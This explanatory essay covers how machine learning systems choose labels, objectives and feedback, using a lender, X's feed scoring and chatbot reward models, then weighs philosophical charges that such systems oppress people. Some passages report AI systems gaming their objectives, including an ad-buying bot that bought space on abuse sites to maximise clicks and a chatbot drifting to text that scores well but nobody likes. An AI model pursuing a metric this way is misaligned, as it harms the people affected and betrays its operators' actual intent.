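# Redesigning the objectives, inputs and user feedback of machine learning to reduce oppression

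## Objectives, inputs and feedback in a machine learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives a rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules to estimate who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another crime. Social media companies use them to order the posts each person sees, and chatbots are built with the same technique. Some critics hold that these systems oppress people, meaning roughly that they unjustly restrict what people can think or do. They blame what designers build the systems to maximise, the past data the systems learn from, and the way the systems collect users' reactions. Reformers have proposed redesigns that range from changing what a system predicts to giving each user an assistant that bargains with platforms for them. Some people think redesign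 does too little, and others object to any redesign that favours one group over another.

The charge of oppression and the proposed remedies concern a few parts that most machine learning systems share. A hypothetical lender can illustrate most of these parts.

### Choosing a label and fitting a model

Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 and has files on 10,000 past borrowers, whose applications its staff decided by judgement. The lender has a fair reason to try a model. The *Introduction* to an online textbook on fairness in machine learning reports that statistical rules have been more accurate than experts in many head-to-head comparisons on fixed tasks.

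The lender has to decide what to predict. It cares about creditworthiness, but no file contains that. Creditworthiness, as *Introduction* points out, is a construct that people made up for the business of extending credit, and nobody simply possesses or lacks it. So the lender picks something its files do contain: whether the borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within the year. This recorded outcome is the label. Write it as y, with y = 1 for a borrower who defaulted in this sense and y = 0 for one who repaid. Another lender might count any missed payment, or only the loans it wrote off, and would get a different model out of the same borrowers. (A label can also carry a bias of its own, as when arrests stand in for crimes.)

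The inputs are the information the model uses to make its prediction. The lender chooses income, existing debt, length of credit history and number of past missed payments. We write these four inputs together as x.

The model, f, is a formula with adjustable settings that turns a person's inputs into a number between 0 and 1, an estimated chance of default. Fitting the model means finding settings that bring these scores as close as possible to what happened to past borrowers. "Close" needs a definition, and that definition is the loss, a number for how bad a given prediction was. A common choice is the squared difference. If the model gave a borrower a score of 0.3 and the borrower repaid, the loss is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09; if the borrower defaulted, it is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The objective function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the average loss over the past cases:

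average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here n is the number of past cases, 10,000 for this lender, and i identifies each one. Borrower i has inputs xᵢ and label yᵢ, and the model gives that borrower the score f(xᵢ). The loss from comparing the score with the label is ℓ, and Σ means "add up over all the borrowers". In a typical training run, the computer starts from arbitrary settings, calculates the average loss, shifts the settings a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until the average stops falling.

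Under squared loss, the best score for people with the same inputs is the share of them who turn out to have the outcome, as the textbook's chapter *Classification* explains. If 30 of 100 past borrowers with exactly the same inputs defaulted, giving all of them a score of 0.5 produces an average loss of 0.25, while a score of 0.3 produces 0.21, the lowest of any score. Real files rarely contain 100 identical borrowers, because the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A learning algorithm therefore has to rely on similar borrowers as well.

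### From a score to a decision

To turn a score into a decision, the lender needs a threshold above which it refuses the loan. The threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. If a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $400, lending to someone with a probability p of defaulting earns an average of 100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p dollars. This is positive only when p is below 0.2, so the lender refuses anyone who scores above 20%. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold would be 0.5. The Columbia University lecture notes *Classification objectives* give the general rule that, when the costs are scaled to add up to 1, the threshold equals the cost of wrongly flagging someone. In this example, that cost is 100/500, or 0.2.

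Now let 1,000 new people apply, of whom 100 would default if they got the loan. That 10% is the base rate, the share of a group that truly has the outcome. Suppose the model sorts them like this:

| | Refused | Given the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Would repay | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

A "positive" is a person the model flags as having the outcome, which here is default, so a positive result is bad news for the borrower. The true positive rate is the share flagged among people who actually default, 60 out of 100. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who would have repaid, 90 out of 900, or 10%. This is easily confused with the share of refused applicants who would have repaid, which is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Both figures count the same 90 people but divide by different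 groups.

Overall, the model is wrong about 130 people in 1,000, or 13%. Notes from Carnegie Mellon University calculate overall error from the two error rates and the base rate. Here, the model wrongly rejects 10% of the 90% who would repay (9% of all applicants) and wrongly approves 40% of the 10% who would not (4%). Approving everybody would be wrong only 10% of the time, but the lender would make $50,000 from the 1,000 applicants instead of $65,000. *Classification* describes a more extreme case in which a rule that always predicts no fatal traffic accident is nearly always right but useless for judging risk.

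Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 40% instead of 20%, the lender might refuse only 30 people who would have repaid, but also only 35 of the 100 who would default. The model's scores are the same in both cases, and somebody at the lender decides how many good borrowers to turn away for each bad one avoided.

### Who bears the errors in an average

The objective function has no term for who is affected by the errors. If a model is used on 90 people from a majority group and 10 from a minority, and errs on 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority, it makes 4.5 mistakes among the 90 and 4 among the 10. Its overall error rate is 8.5%, which does not show that the model fails the minority eight times as often.

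Training can favour such a model. Suppose another model errs on 8% of the majority and 15% of the minority. Its overall error rate is 7.2 + 1.5 = 8.7%, which is slightly higher, so a procedure that minimises average error would reject it, even though it cuts the minority's error rate by more than half. With these group sizes, lowering the majority's error rate by one percentage point reduces average error as much as lowering the minority's by nine.

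Scarce data can add to the gap. *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (Hardt, 2016) describes a group that has few records and differs from everyone else in ways that matter to the prediction. Accuracy generally rises with the amount of data, so a model is likely to make more mistakes about that group. For example, a lender's model might flag too many members who pay back their loans as high risk. One response is to add a fairness requirement to the objective.

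### Results become the next training data

The lender acts on the scores, waits a year and records what happened. The lender then adds the new records to the old ones and fits the model again. *Introduction* describes this as a loop whose four stages are measurement, learning, action and feedback.

The new records are not a fair sample of the applicants, though, because only the 850 people who got loans can repay or default. Of these, 40 default, a rate of 4.7%, compared with 10% if every applicant had received a loan. The 150 refused applicants have no label, so the lender cannot see that it wrongly refused 90 people who would have repaid. A real lender could fill in only the middle column of the table above.

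*Classification* warns that a prediction often affects the outcome, although the mathematics of fitting a model assumes it cannot. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it, and a lender that charges risky borrowers more may push some of them into the default it predicted. Such feedback loops matter even more in systems that update constantly.

### How a feed scores posts

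A social media feed must immediately rank a large pool of candidate posts for each viewer. The company may want advertising revenue, satisfied users and perhaps a healthier public life, but those goals don't determine which post to show at a given moment. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), and it explains why platforms turned to engagement: clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. Each time a person scrolls past a post, the platform records whether and how they reacted.

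The platform X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its "For You" feed. In the version that X (2026) documented in May, a model takes the viewer's history of engagement and a candidate post, and predicts the probability of 15 separate actions, among them liking, replying, blocking the author and reporting the post. This part resembles the lender's model, with "did the viewer reply?" in place of "did the borrower default?". A second step then combines the predictions into one score:

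score = Σ ( weightₖ × P(actionₖ) )

P(actionₖ) is the predicted probability that this viewer will take action k, and weightₖ is a number the designers set for that action, which is negative for actions such as muting or reporting. The feed sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones.

In August 2026, Social Media Today reported a set of weights from the code, some of them rounded. The table applies five of these weights to two invented posts, one a friend's holiday photo and the other an argument about local politics.

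| Action | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: points | Argument: probability | Argument: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.4% | 0.080 |
| "Not interested" | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.3% | −0.129 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.104 | | 0.224 |

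The argument ranks first, although the viewer is five times as likely to like the photo and twice as likely to report the argument. Change the weight on replies from 5 to 1 and the order flips, to 0.064 for the photo and −0.016 for the argument, with no change in any prediction. (The probabilities are generous. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post below 1% on most platforms.)

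The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* works through the August code and explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities. The formula does not count likes or reports already received, so the common reading that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. The blog post also describes adjustments made after the sum. For instance, an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%.

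Designers often revise the weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the public code, the weight for "not interested" had moved in steps from −43.2 to −55.72 by late 2026. Facebook's 2018 formula had the same basic form. Narayanan reports that Facebook's engineers once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like, then cut this to 1.5 times in 2020.

### How ratings shape a chatbot

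To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. The objective is again an average loss over cases, and the label is whatever came next in the text. At this stage the model continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant, so the developer trains it further on people's opinions of its answers. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

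In a common version, raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score s. The gap between two scores translates into a predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here e is the constant 2.718... If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Fitting adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The chatbot then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the original language model, because without it the chatbot can learn to produce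 strange text that scores well but that no rater would have liked.

The label in this procedure is a rater's preference between two answers. It reflects whether the preferred answer was true, or helped the user a month later, only to the extent that the rater could judge these things and cared about them. Developers can also collect ratings from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or from other AI models.

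### Where the designer chooses

People, not the mathematics, settle each of the following, and most proposed redesigns work by changing at least one.

| Choice | Lender | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 90 days behind within the year | Whether the viewer took each action | Which answer the rater preferred |
| Inputs | Income, debt, credit history, missed payments | The viewer's past engagement and the post | The conversation so far |
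| Loss or objective | Average squared error | Prediction error, then a weighted sum of actions | Error in predicting raters, then reward minus a penalty |
| Threshold or other rule for acting | Refuse above 20% | Show the highest scores | Usually none: the model writes an answer |
| Feedback signal | Repayment by people who got loans | Likes, replies, mutes, time spent | Raters' comparisons, users' thumbs |

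The choices also depend on one another. If the lender counted any missed payment as a default, the base rate might rise from 10% to 30%. Most of those borrowers would pay in the end, so the average "default" would cost far less than $400, and a threshold of 20% would turn away many profitable customers. Changing only the label could make the system worse by the lender's own measure.

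## Why critics call machine learning oppressive

Critics who call machine learning oppressive disagree about what the word means, but they mean something worse than a model that makes mistakes, makes more of them about one group than another, or annoys people.

### Two meanings of oppression

In an interview with the Sam M. Walton College of Business, Amber Young, who studies information systems at the University of Arkansas, defines oppression as unjust control of a person's thoughts or actions. Control has to mean more than influence, or every advertisement would count as control. It also has to be unjust, so stopping a drunk driver isn't oppression. The definition doesn't mention groups, so one person alone can be oppressed.

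In *Five Faces of Oppression*, the political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2014) applies the word "oppression" only to social groups. Members of a social group share a history and a social position, and usually find themselves in the group without having chosen it. People who merely drive the same make of car are not a social group in this sense. Ordinary habits, stereotypes and bureaucratic rules can oppress a social group without a tyrant, and the people who keep these going are "usually simply doing their jobs or living their lives".

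Iris Marion Young doubts that one definition of oppression could fit every oppressed group, so she describes five forms, any one of which is enough to call a group oppressed. The legal scholar Naudts (2024) applies all five to data-driven systems in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*.

| Form | Meaning | An example Naudts gives |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | One group's work mainly benefits another | Low-paid workers label violent and sexual content, often without psychological support, so that others get better products |
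| Marginalization | Society shuts a group out of useful participation | A Boston app detected potholes through smartphones, which few older and poorer residents owned |
| Powerlessness | People must take orders and rarely get to give them | People have no say in what companies collect about them or how they rank them |
| Cultural imperialism | A dominant group's experience becomes the norm | Airport scanners built around a fixed idea of male and female bodies flag transgender travellers as threats |
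| Violence | A group lives with attacks that society tolerates | Transgender travellers learn to expect invasive searches |

The two definitions differ on whether groups that only a computer identifies can be oppressed. Suppose a shopping site uses a model to find that people who buy cat food after midnight will pay more for everything, and then charges them more. Naudts would accept that these shoppers may have suffered an injustice but would not call it oppression, because they share no social position outside the site. Amber Young's definition could cover them if the site's power over them amounted to control. Naudts also distinguishes oppression from domination, which exists whenever someone can interfere arbitrarily with another person's choices, even if they never do.

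Some philosophers find even the group-based account too broad. Spinner-Halev, in *Land, Culture and Justice*, agrees that working-class people are oppressed, for example by failing schools, but argues that equal opportunity and better work don't require special rights for groups.

### Bias, unfair shares and inconvenience

Frye (1983), in *Oppression*, distinguishes oppression from ordinary misfortune by asking whether a barrier belongs to a larger structure that holds a group in place. Frye compares the structure to a birdcage. Someone who studies a single wire can't see why the bird doesn't fly around it until they look at the whole cage. A rich man who breaks a leg skiing is in pain but not oppressed. Having to drive on one side of the road isn't oppressive either, because the rule restricts everybody and benefits nearly everybody.

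By this test, a spam filter that loses an email is an inconvenience. A low credit score could contribute to oppression if landlords and employers use it as well as lenders, and if people from the same group keep getting low scores.

Statistical bias, meaning systematic inaccuracy, is different again. The lender described earlier refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 20%. Suppose that 25% of applicants from one neighbourhood would default, because employers refused for decades to hire its residents, and that 8% would default elsewhere. If the files contain nothing else that distinguishes applicants, the model gives everyone from that neighbourhood a score of 0.25. This score matches the neighbourhood's default rate, so it is not statistically biased, but the lender turns away every applicant from there, including the 75 in every 100 who would have repaid. The sociologist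 Zajko (2020) argues in *Conservative AI and social inequality* that reducing bias is not the same as reducing oppression, because an accurate model can reproduce an unjust pattern.

Iris Marion Young accepts that oppression often produces unfair shares of things like loans or jobs, but thinks it also concerns who makes the decisions and whose way of life counts as normal. Naudts adds that a lender could equalise approvals among applicants and still do nothing for people who never had the means to apply.

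The opposite of oppression is emancipation, which has no agreed definition either. Amber Young, Zhu and Venkatesh, in *Emancipation Research in Information Systems*, found 232 papers in a literature search and settled on 55 empirical studies for closer analysis. They sorted the research by the freedom at stake:

- Freedom to act, or agency. A system that monitors workers and punishes slow ones threatens it.
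- Freedom to express oneself, or dialogue. The design of a discussion site affects who gets a hearing.
- Freedom to belong, or inclusion. People without internet access lose it when services move online.
- Freedom to think, or rationality. A system can hide information or present it in a way that distorts people's judgement.

They treat emancipation as a matter of degree and concede that applying the word to trivial business problems could belittle people who suffered slavery or colonisation.

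### The argument that the design itself oppresses

In 2021 Gerald Kane, Amber Young, Ann Majchrzak and Sam Ransbotham published a theory paper in the journal MIS Quarterly that brought the charge against machine learning as such. They imagined a future called Informania, in which learning systems monitor and steer most of what people do, and argued that present trends lead there even if nobody intends it. Grant (2021), in *Avoiding an Oppressive Future of Machine Learning*, a summary with the same title as the paper, reports that they consider these systems "inherently oppressive" compared with software that people program by hand. With every step written out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

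1. Machine learning systems maximise outcomes chosen by the organisation that runs them, usually for its own benefit.
2. They learn from the past, so they repeat it, including its injustices.
3. The people they affect cannot inspect how they work.
4. They take feedback as traces of behaviour, without asking.
5. A system with these features unjustly restricts what people can do or think.
6. So machine learning is oppressive by design.

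The claims about goals, past data, opacity and feedback describe how systems work, and only the claim about unjust restriction connects them to oppression. In one of the paper's examples of that connection, Grant says that a news feed that selects articles by a person's past behaviour controls what information they have for making decisions, and so limits their freedom to think.

### Whether machine learning systems have these features

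Organisations do usually choose the goal, and the consequences can be terrible even when nobody means harm. Amber Young describes a bot that bought advertising space for large companies and learned to maximise clicks and page views. The marketing staff could see those totals, but not where the advertisements appeared. Clicks and page views were highest on sites with child sexual abuse material, so the bot bought more and more space there, following a rule that no employee would have written by hand. Young also says that YouTube's recommendation system learned to lead viewers towards extreme content, though researchers dispute how often this happens. But an organisation's goal can also match its users'. A translation service keeps its customers by translating well, and a person can train a spam filter on their own mail solely for their own benefit.

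A model fitted to past cases predicts that new ones will resemble them. Whether this makes the past repeat itself depends on how people use the prediction. Grant mentions someone who wants to change careers and meets a system that uses their job history to predict the work they want next. That system does push the person toward repeating their past. But a school can use the same technique to identify students who are likely to drop out and help them stay. Hand-written rules can also preserve an old hierarchy, as when a university favours the children of its graduates.

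People could inspect the lender's four-input model if the formula were simple enough and the lender were willing to publish it. Larger models are harder to inspect. A company may keep its model secret, or the model may be so complicated that even an expert can't say why it gave a particular answer. Publishing the code, as X has done with much of its feed, addresses only the secrecy.

The claim about feedback has two versions: that systems take too much information from people, or that they take too little account of their views. In the Sam M. Walton College of Business interview, Amber Young says that systems often keep feedback as "trace" data such as keystrokes, which they collect indirectly and often without the user's knowledge. In Grant's summary, the complaint is that systems "typically don't incorporate user feedback". Both versions can apply to a feed that records every pause in scrolling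 but gives users no way to report that it makes them miserable. Only Grant's version fits the lender, which collects no clicks and gives refused applicants no way to correct it. Neither fits a chatbot that learns from its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, since it asks for their opinion and uses it.

All four features are common, then, and none is universal.

### What opacity does to people

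Of the four, opacity is most plausibly a harm in itself. In *Freedom at Work* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh imagines a society that an algorithm has made perfectly just but that nobody can understand. Many people sense that something is still wrong. Vredenburgh explains that people need to know how their institutions work, and for what purpose, to decide whether to support them, oppose them or leave. This knowledge also helps them do their own jobs well, because no job description covers every situation. People who can't get it are alienated, even if everyone treats them justly.

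Vredenburgh doesn't think unreadable code is the main obstacle to judging an automated system. Someone who thinks bail should never depend on money doesn't need to know how the software calculated the amount. When Indiana automated its welfare system, denied applications doubled to more than a million in three years. The system labelled any paperwork error a "failure to cooperate", which automatically led to a loss of benefits. An applicant can judge the system by that rule without seeing its code.

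Vredenburgh worries more about how companies organise work around AI. Ayesha, a gig worker in Hyderabad, gets paid to compare a driver's selfie with the photo on file when Uber's software can't match them. Other workers label images without knowing what the collection is for, so they can't tell whether they are contributing to something good. They usually work alone on platforms that don't let them talk to each other, although some find colleagues through online forums and messaging apps. A narrow target can also push out a job's other purposes, much as teachers under pressure from standardised tests teach to the test.

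This complaint is serious, but it differs from the charge that someone unjustly controls what people do. Vredenburgh's argument starts from a fully just society. Opacity comes closer to oppression where injustice already exists, because it stops people from noticing or proving the injustice.

### A hospital alarm with every feature

A machine learning system can have every feature in the critics' argument without oppressing anyone. For example, a hospital might install an alarm that estimates, from pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results, which patients will become dangerously ill in the next six hours. The hospital chooses the goal of reducing emergency transfers to intensive care. The alarm is trained on past patients' data, and neither patients nor nurses can follow its calculations. It also adjusts itself according to how quickly nurses silence it, though nobody asked them about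 this. When it sounds, a nurse checks on the patient.

The alarm could become oppressive. If doctors used to order fewer tests for one ethnic group, the alarm might keep missing those patients. A manager could also use the silencing times to punish nurses. In either case, the four features would be the same, and the oppression would come from an injustice in the records or a new use of the data.

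Kane and colleagues reasonably answer that they fear a whole society of such systems more than any single one. Frye's birdcage supports them, because a wire that is harmless alone can still be part of a cage. An applicant whom one company's hiring model scores badly loses one job, but if every employer buys the same model, that applicant may not find work anywhere. That is a good reason to examine systems together. It doesn't make oppression part of machine learning's nature, because employers decide whether to buy the same model and lawmakers decide whether to let them.

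The remedy that Kane and colleagues propose also conflicts with the claim that machine learning is inherently oppressive. They want to build an assistant that would use machine learning to represent a user in dealings with platforms. To do this, they modify what they call the basic machine learning model in four ways. If those modifications work, the problem was in the basic model and not in learning from data. Amber Young similarly argues in the interview that machines that can be tools of oppression can also be tools of emancipation.

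### Robodebt, which learned nothing

A government can do comparable harm with arithmetic. From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight because their benefits depended on it. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* explains that the scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had declared.

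Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns the student A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. Under a made-up rule that withdraws 50 cents of benefit for each dollar earned above A$200, that income would reduce the benefit to A$100 a fortnight. The formula produces a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, when the student owes nothing. It is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so its errors fell on people with irregular work.

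The Robodebt formula was simple enough for anyone to follow, with no labels, training or loss to minimise. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that this simplicity made the harm entirely predictable. The procedure around the formula trapped people. The scheme issued debts without meaningful human review and left recipients to prove their innocence, for instance by producing payslips from the period in question, which many couldn't do.

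Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims above 500,000. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and it cost the government about A$565 million. The royal commission that investigated it reported in 2023 and concluded that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

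Robodebt fits both definitions of oppression fairly well. The government used unlawful demands to control what people did with their money. Iris Marion Young had described how people who depend on welfare offices face arbitrary and punitive treatment that others escape. The scheme had some of the features that Kane and colleagues list, since the government chose the goal of saving money and gave the people affected little chance to answer. But it didn't learn from data, so this kind of harm can occur without machine learning. The hospital alarm suggests that machine learning doesn't always cause such harm.

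### Blaming the business model

Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, blames capitalism rather than the technology. In a line that Grant sets against the paper, she writes that capitalism "assigns the price tag of subjugation and helplessness". On this view, a social media company watches its users closely because advertisers pay for the result, and the same software under a different business model might leave people alone.

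This explains much about feeds but less about Robodebt, whose operator sold no advertising and had no shareholders. It also understates the technology's role. Amber Young observes that monitoring an ordinary person used to take more effort than it was worth, and that AI has greatly reduced that effort. The advertising bot's harm required both a company that wanted clicks and a machine learning technique that could find places to get them that no one at the company had thought of.

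### The structural charge

Other critics are concerned more with the surrounding social hierarchy than with any one technique or company. *Decolonial AI* (2020) defines algorithmic oppression as the use of automated, data-driven systems to extend the unjust subordination of one social group and the privileges of another. It credits earlier work by Safiya Noble, who wrote the 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*. According to Turner, Wood and D'Ignazio in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Noble found that search algorithms routinely dehumanise Black women and girls.

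The computer scientist Hampton (2021), in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*, objects to calling such results "bias" because the word makes the harm sound accidental and hides the institutions behind it. For the same reason, Hampton doubts that hiring more Black engineers would solve the problem, and quotes Ruha Benjamin, who calls a more diverse team "an inadequate solution" to discriminatory design that grows out of racism and capitalism. Hampton also maintains that much of the harm is intentional. Intent is hard to establish for most systems, but the charge of oppression doesn't depend on it, since Iris Marion Young's account allows for oppression by people who mean well. Hampton agrees that outcomes matter more than intentions.

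Zajko uses examples from class, gender and race to show what a focus on bias leaves out. In a world without bias, predatory lenders could target everyone equally. Software that guesses people's sex from photographs could be equally accurate for men and women and still force everybody into two categories. Better data might make a police force's predictions more accurate, but it wouldn't settle whether policing is the right way to make people safe. Zajko calls the usual approach "conservative", meaning that it preserves the existing order. Zajko also accepts that parts of that order are worth keeping. *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) similarly holds that mathematical fairness methods cannot deal with systemic inequality.

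The hospital alarm is a weaker objection to the structural charge than to the argument from design, because the structural charge makes no claim about what every learning system must do. Zajko thinks AI can also be built to counter inequality. But critics have to prove the charge for each system, by showing that the system leaves a disadvantaged group worse off, or helps to keep it disadvantaged, compared with whatever people would use instead. Without that comparison, almost any tool that leaves society unchanged would count as oppressive, including a paper form. According to Naudts, automation adds reach, because software applies a classification to everyone in the same way and other organisations can store and reuse it, whereas one clerk's prejudice affects the people that clerk deals with.

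### A claim about common choices

The evidence supports a weaker claim than the one Kane and colleagues make. Organisations often build learning systems around goals that the people affected did not help choose. They often treat the past as a guide to what people deserve or want, give no usable reasons for decisions, and take people's behaviour as consent. When people cannot avoid such a system, these choices make unjust control easier to impose and harder to resist, especially if those people already belong to a group with little power.

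A claim of this kind needs evidence about each system and its setting, which the argument from design was meant to make unnecessary. It also allows that a system could be repaired without giving up machine learning. The lender could choose its goal together with borrowers' groups, check its files for signs of past discrimination, tell each refused applicant which inputs counted against them and let them dispute the record. But it might still refuse everyone from the poorer neighbourhood, because these changes would not alter the 25% default rate.

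## What a redesign is supposed to achieve

If a lender redesigns its model and still refuses everyone from the poorer neighbourhood, whether the redesign has failed depends on its aim. Some people want one rule for everybody. Others want to end the low standing of certain groups, repair past wrongs, or leave people freer to run their own lives. These aims can require different models.

### A university with 350 places

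Suppose the university has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two racial groups, A and B. A model predicts first-year grades from an entrance exam equally well for both groups. Nearly everyone in group A went to a well-funded school, while nearly everyone in group B went to a school that the state had underfunded for decades as it kept the two groups in separate districts.

| Exam score | Group A | Group B |
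|---|---|---|
| 90 or more | 100 | 20 |
| 80–89 | 150 | 80 |
| 70–79 | 150 | 150 |
| Below 70 | 100 | 250 |

If the university admits everyone who scores at least 80, it takes 250 applicants from group A (50% of the group) and 100 from group B (20%). Suppose also that researchers have compared similar pupils in well-funded and poorly funded schools and found that poor funding lowers a pupil's score by about 10 points. The exam then accurately measures what applicants have learned, and their scores partly reflect how much the state spent on them.

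### Equal treatment

The legal principle of anti-classification forbids treating people differently because of race, sex or a similar category. By this standard, the model should maximise the predicted grades of the admitted class, using the same formula for everyone and ignoring group. The university admits 250 and 100.

Defenders of equal treatment argue that rejecting an applicant in group A who scores 83 to improve a group total penalizes that person for a school system other people designed. They also distrust officials who sort people by race, since governments have mostly done it to hurt someone. A flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that permits sorting for good reasons.

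But equal treatment can perpetuate past disadvantage. If nothing changes, the university will admit 7,500 people from group A and 3,000 from group B over 30 years. Graduates tend to earn more and settle in richer districts. Where local taxes pay for schools, this generation's admissions therefore help produce the next generation's exam gap, even if nobody in the admissions office mentions race.

The usual reply is that a university is the wrong place to fix this. Equal school funding would help all 500 applicants in group B and pupils who never apply, while extra places help only those near the cut-off. Equal treatment also allows help based on need, such as extra credit for applicants of any race from underfunded schools. This is a good argument for starting with schools, but better schools will come too late for this year's applicants.

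Deleting a column such as gender from the data may not be enough to achieve equal treatment. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, describes a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon left out applicants' gender but trained the tool on ten years of employment data from a mostly male industry. The tool marked down any application with signs that a woman had written it. Someone who believes in equal treatment should condemn it as firmly as anyone else.

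### Ending group subordination

Anti-subordination is the principle that a practice is wrong if it keeps a disadvantaged group in a lower position, even when it treats everyone alike. Its supporters object that a ban on racial classification would forbid a university from excluding a disadvantaged group and from giving that group extra places for the same reason, although the first policy adds to a hierarchy and the second reduces it. They add that a group's low standing affects even its successful members, because people who rarely meet a judge or surgeon from the group may go on doubting the ones they do meet.

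American law absorbed part of this idea in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, describes the case. Duke Power required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs, and both disproportionately kept out Black workers. The Court ruled that innocent intentions do not excuse procedures that act as "built-in headwinds". It also noted that the Black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools, so the facts resemble those of the admissions case.

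The resulting legal claim is called disparate impact. In employment it has three steps:

1. The challenger shows that a particular practice causes a group disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The challenger can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

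By analogy, the university would probably pass the second step, because its exam predicts grades. Suppose a challenger then finds that a model using both the exam and each applicant's rank within their own school predicts grades just as well, and admits 225 people from group A and 125 from group B. The university would have to switch to that model or lose the challenge.

A more ambitious version puts the hierarchy into the objective:

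objective = average predicted grade − λ × (admission rate of A − admission rate of B)

The weight λ sets how heavily the university counts the gap in admission rates against a class. Suppose a class chosen by exam alone would average 3.10 on a four-point scale, with a gap of 0.30, and a class with 175 from each group would average 3.04, with no gap. The university then prefers the second class whenever λ is above 0.2. At λ = 0, the formula is equal treatment.

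Somebody has to decide which groups get this protection and for how long. The legal scholar Owen Fiss, who gave the principle its classic statement in 1976, reserved it for groups that had been at the bottom for a long time and had little political power. That leaves hard cases. Group A may include refugees who arrived last year, and group B may include millionaires. Women in group B may face obstacles that neither its men nor the women in group A do. *A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) argues that counting ever smaller subgroups doesn't solve the problem and that such formal methods risk neglecting structural inequality. As for duration, in 2003 the Supreme Court allowed universities to consider race in admissions and said it expected the need to disappear within 25 years. In 2023 it ruled against race-conscious admissions at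 Harvard and the University of North Carolina, partly because their programmes had no clear end point.

Supporters can reply that legislatures make comparable judgements whenever they decide who counts as disabled or poor. They could also state in the rule when it should end, for example by setting λ to zero once school funding and graduation rates have been equal for ten years. People could then inspect the judgement, though they would still argue over it.

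### Repairing past wrongs

Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang want designers to start from the injustice that produced the data. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, they accuse the field of fair machine learning of "algorithmic idealism". In a later essay of the same name, Davis explains this as the mistaken belief that good enough data and precise enough mathematics would reveal a meritocracy that already exists in society. The three want designers to use social categories to correct for past harm, and to abandon a system if it can't be fixed.

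Their own example is Amazon's recruitment tool. Johnson reports that they would make gender "a primary variable on which to optimize". The tool would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and might lower scores associated with stereotypes of white men. It would also correct for age, race and disability in combination.

For the university, a reparative model would maximise the grades that applicants could have earned if the state had funded their schools fairly. It would add 10 points to the score of anyone from an underfunded school. If scores are evenly spread within each band, the cut-off for the original score becomes about 85 for group A and 75 for group B, and each group gets 175 places. This is attractive because the points compensate pupils for what the state took from them, rather than doing them a favour. The size of the loss determines the size of the adjustment,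 whereas nothing comparable determines λ.

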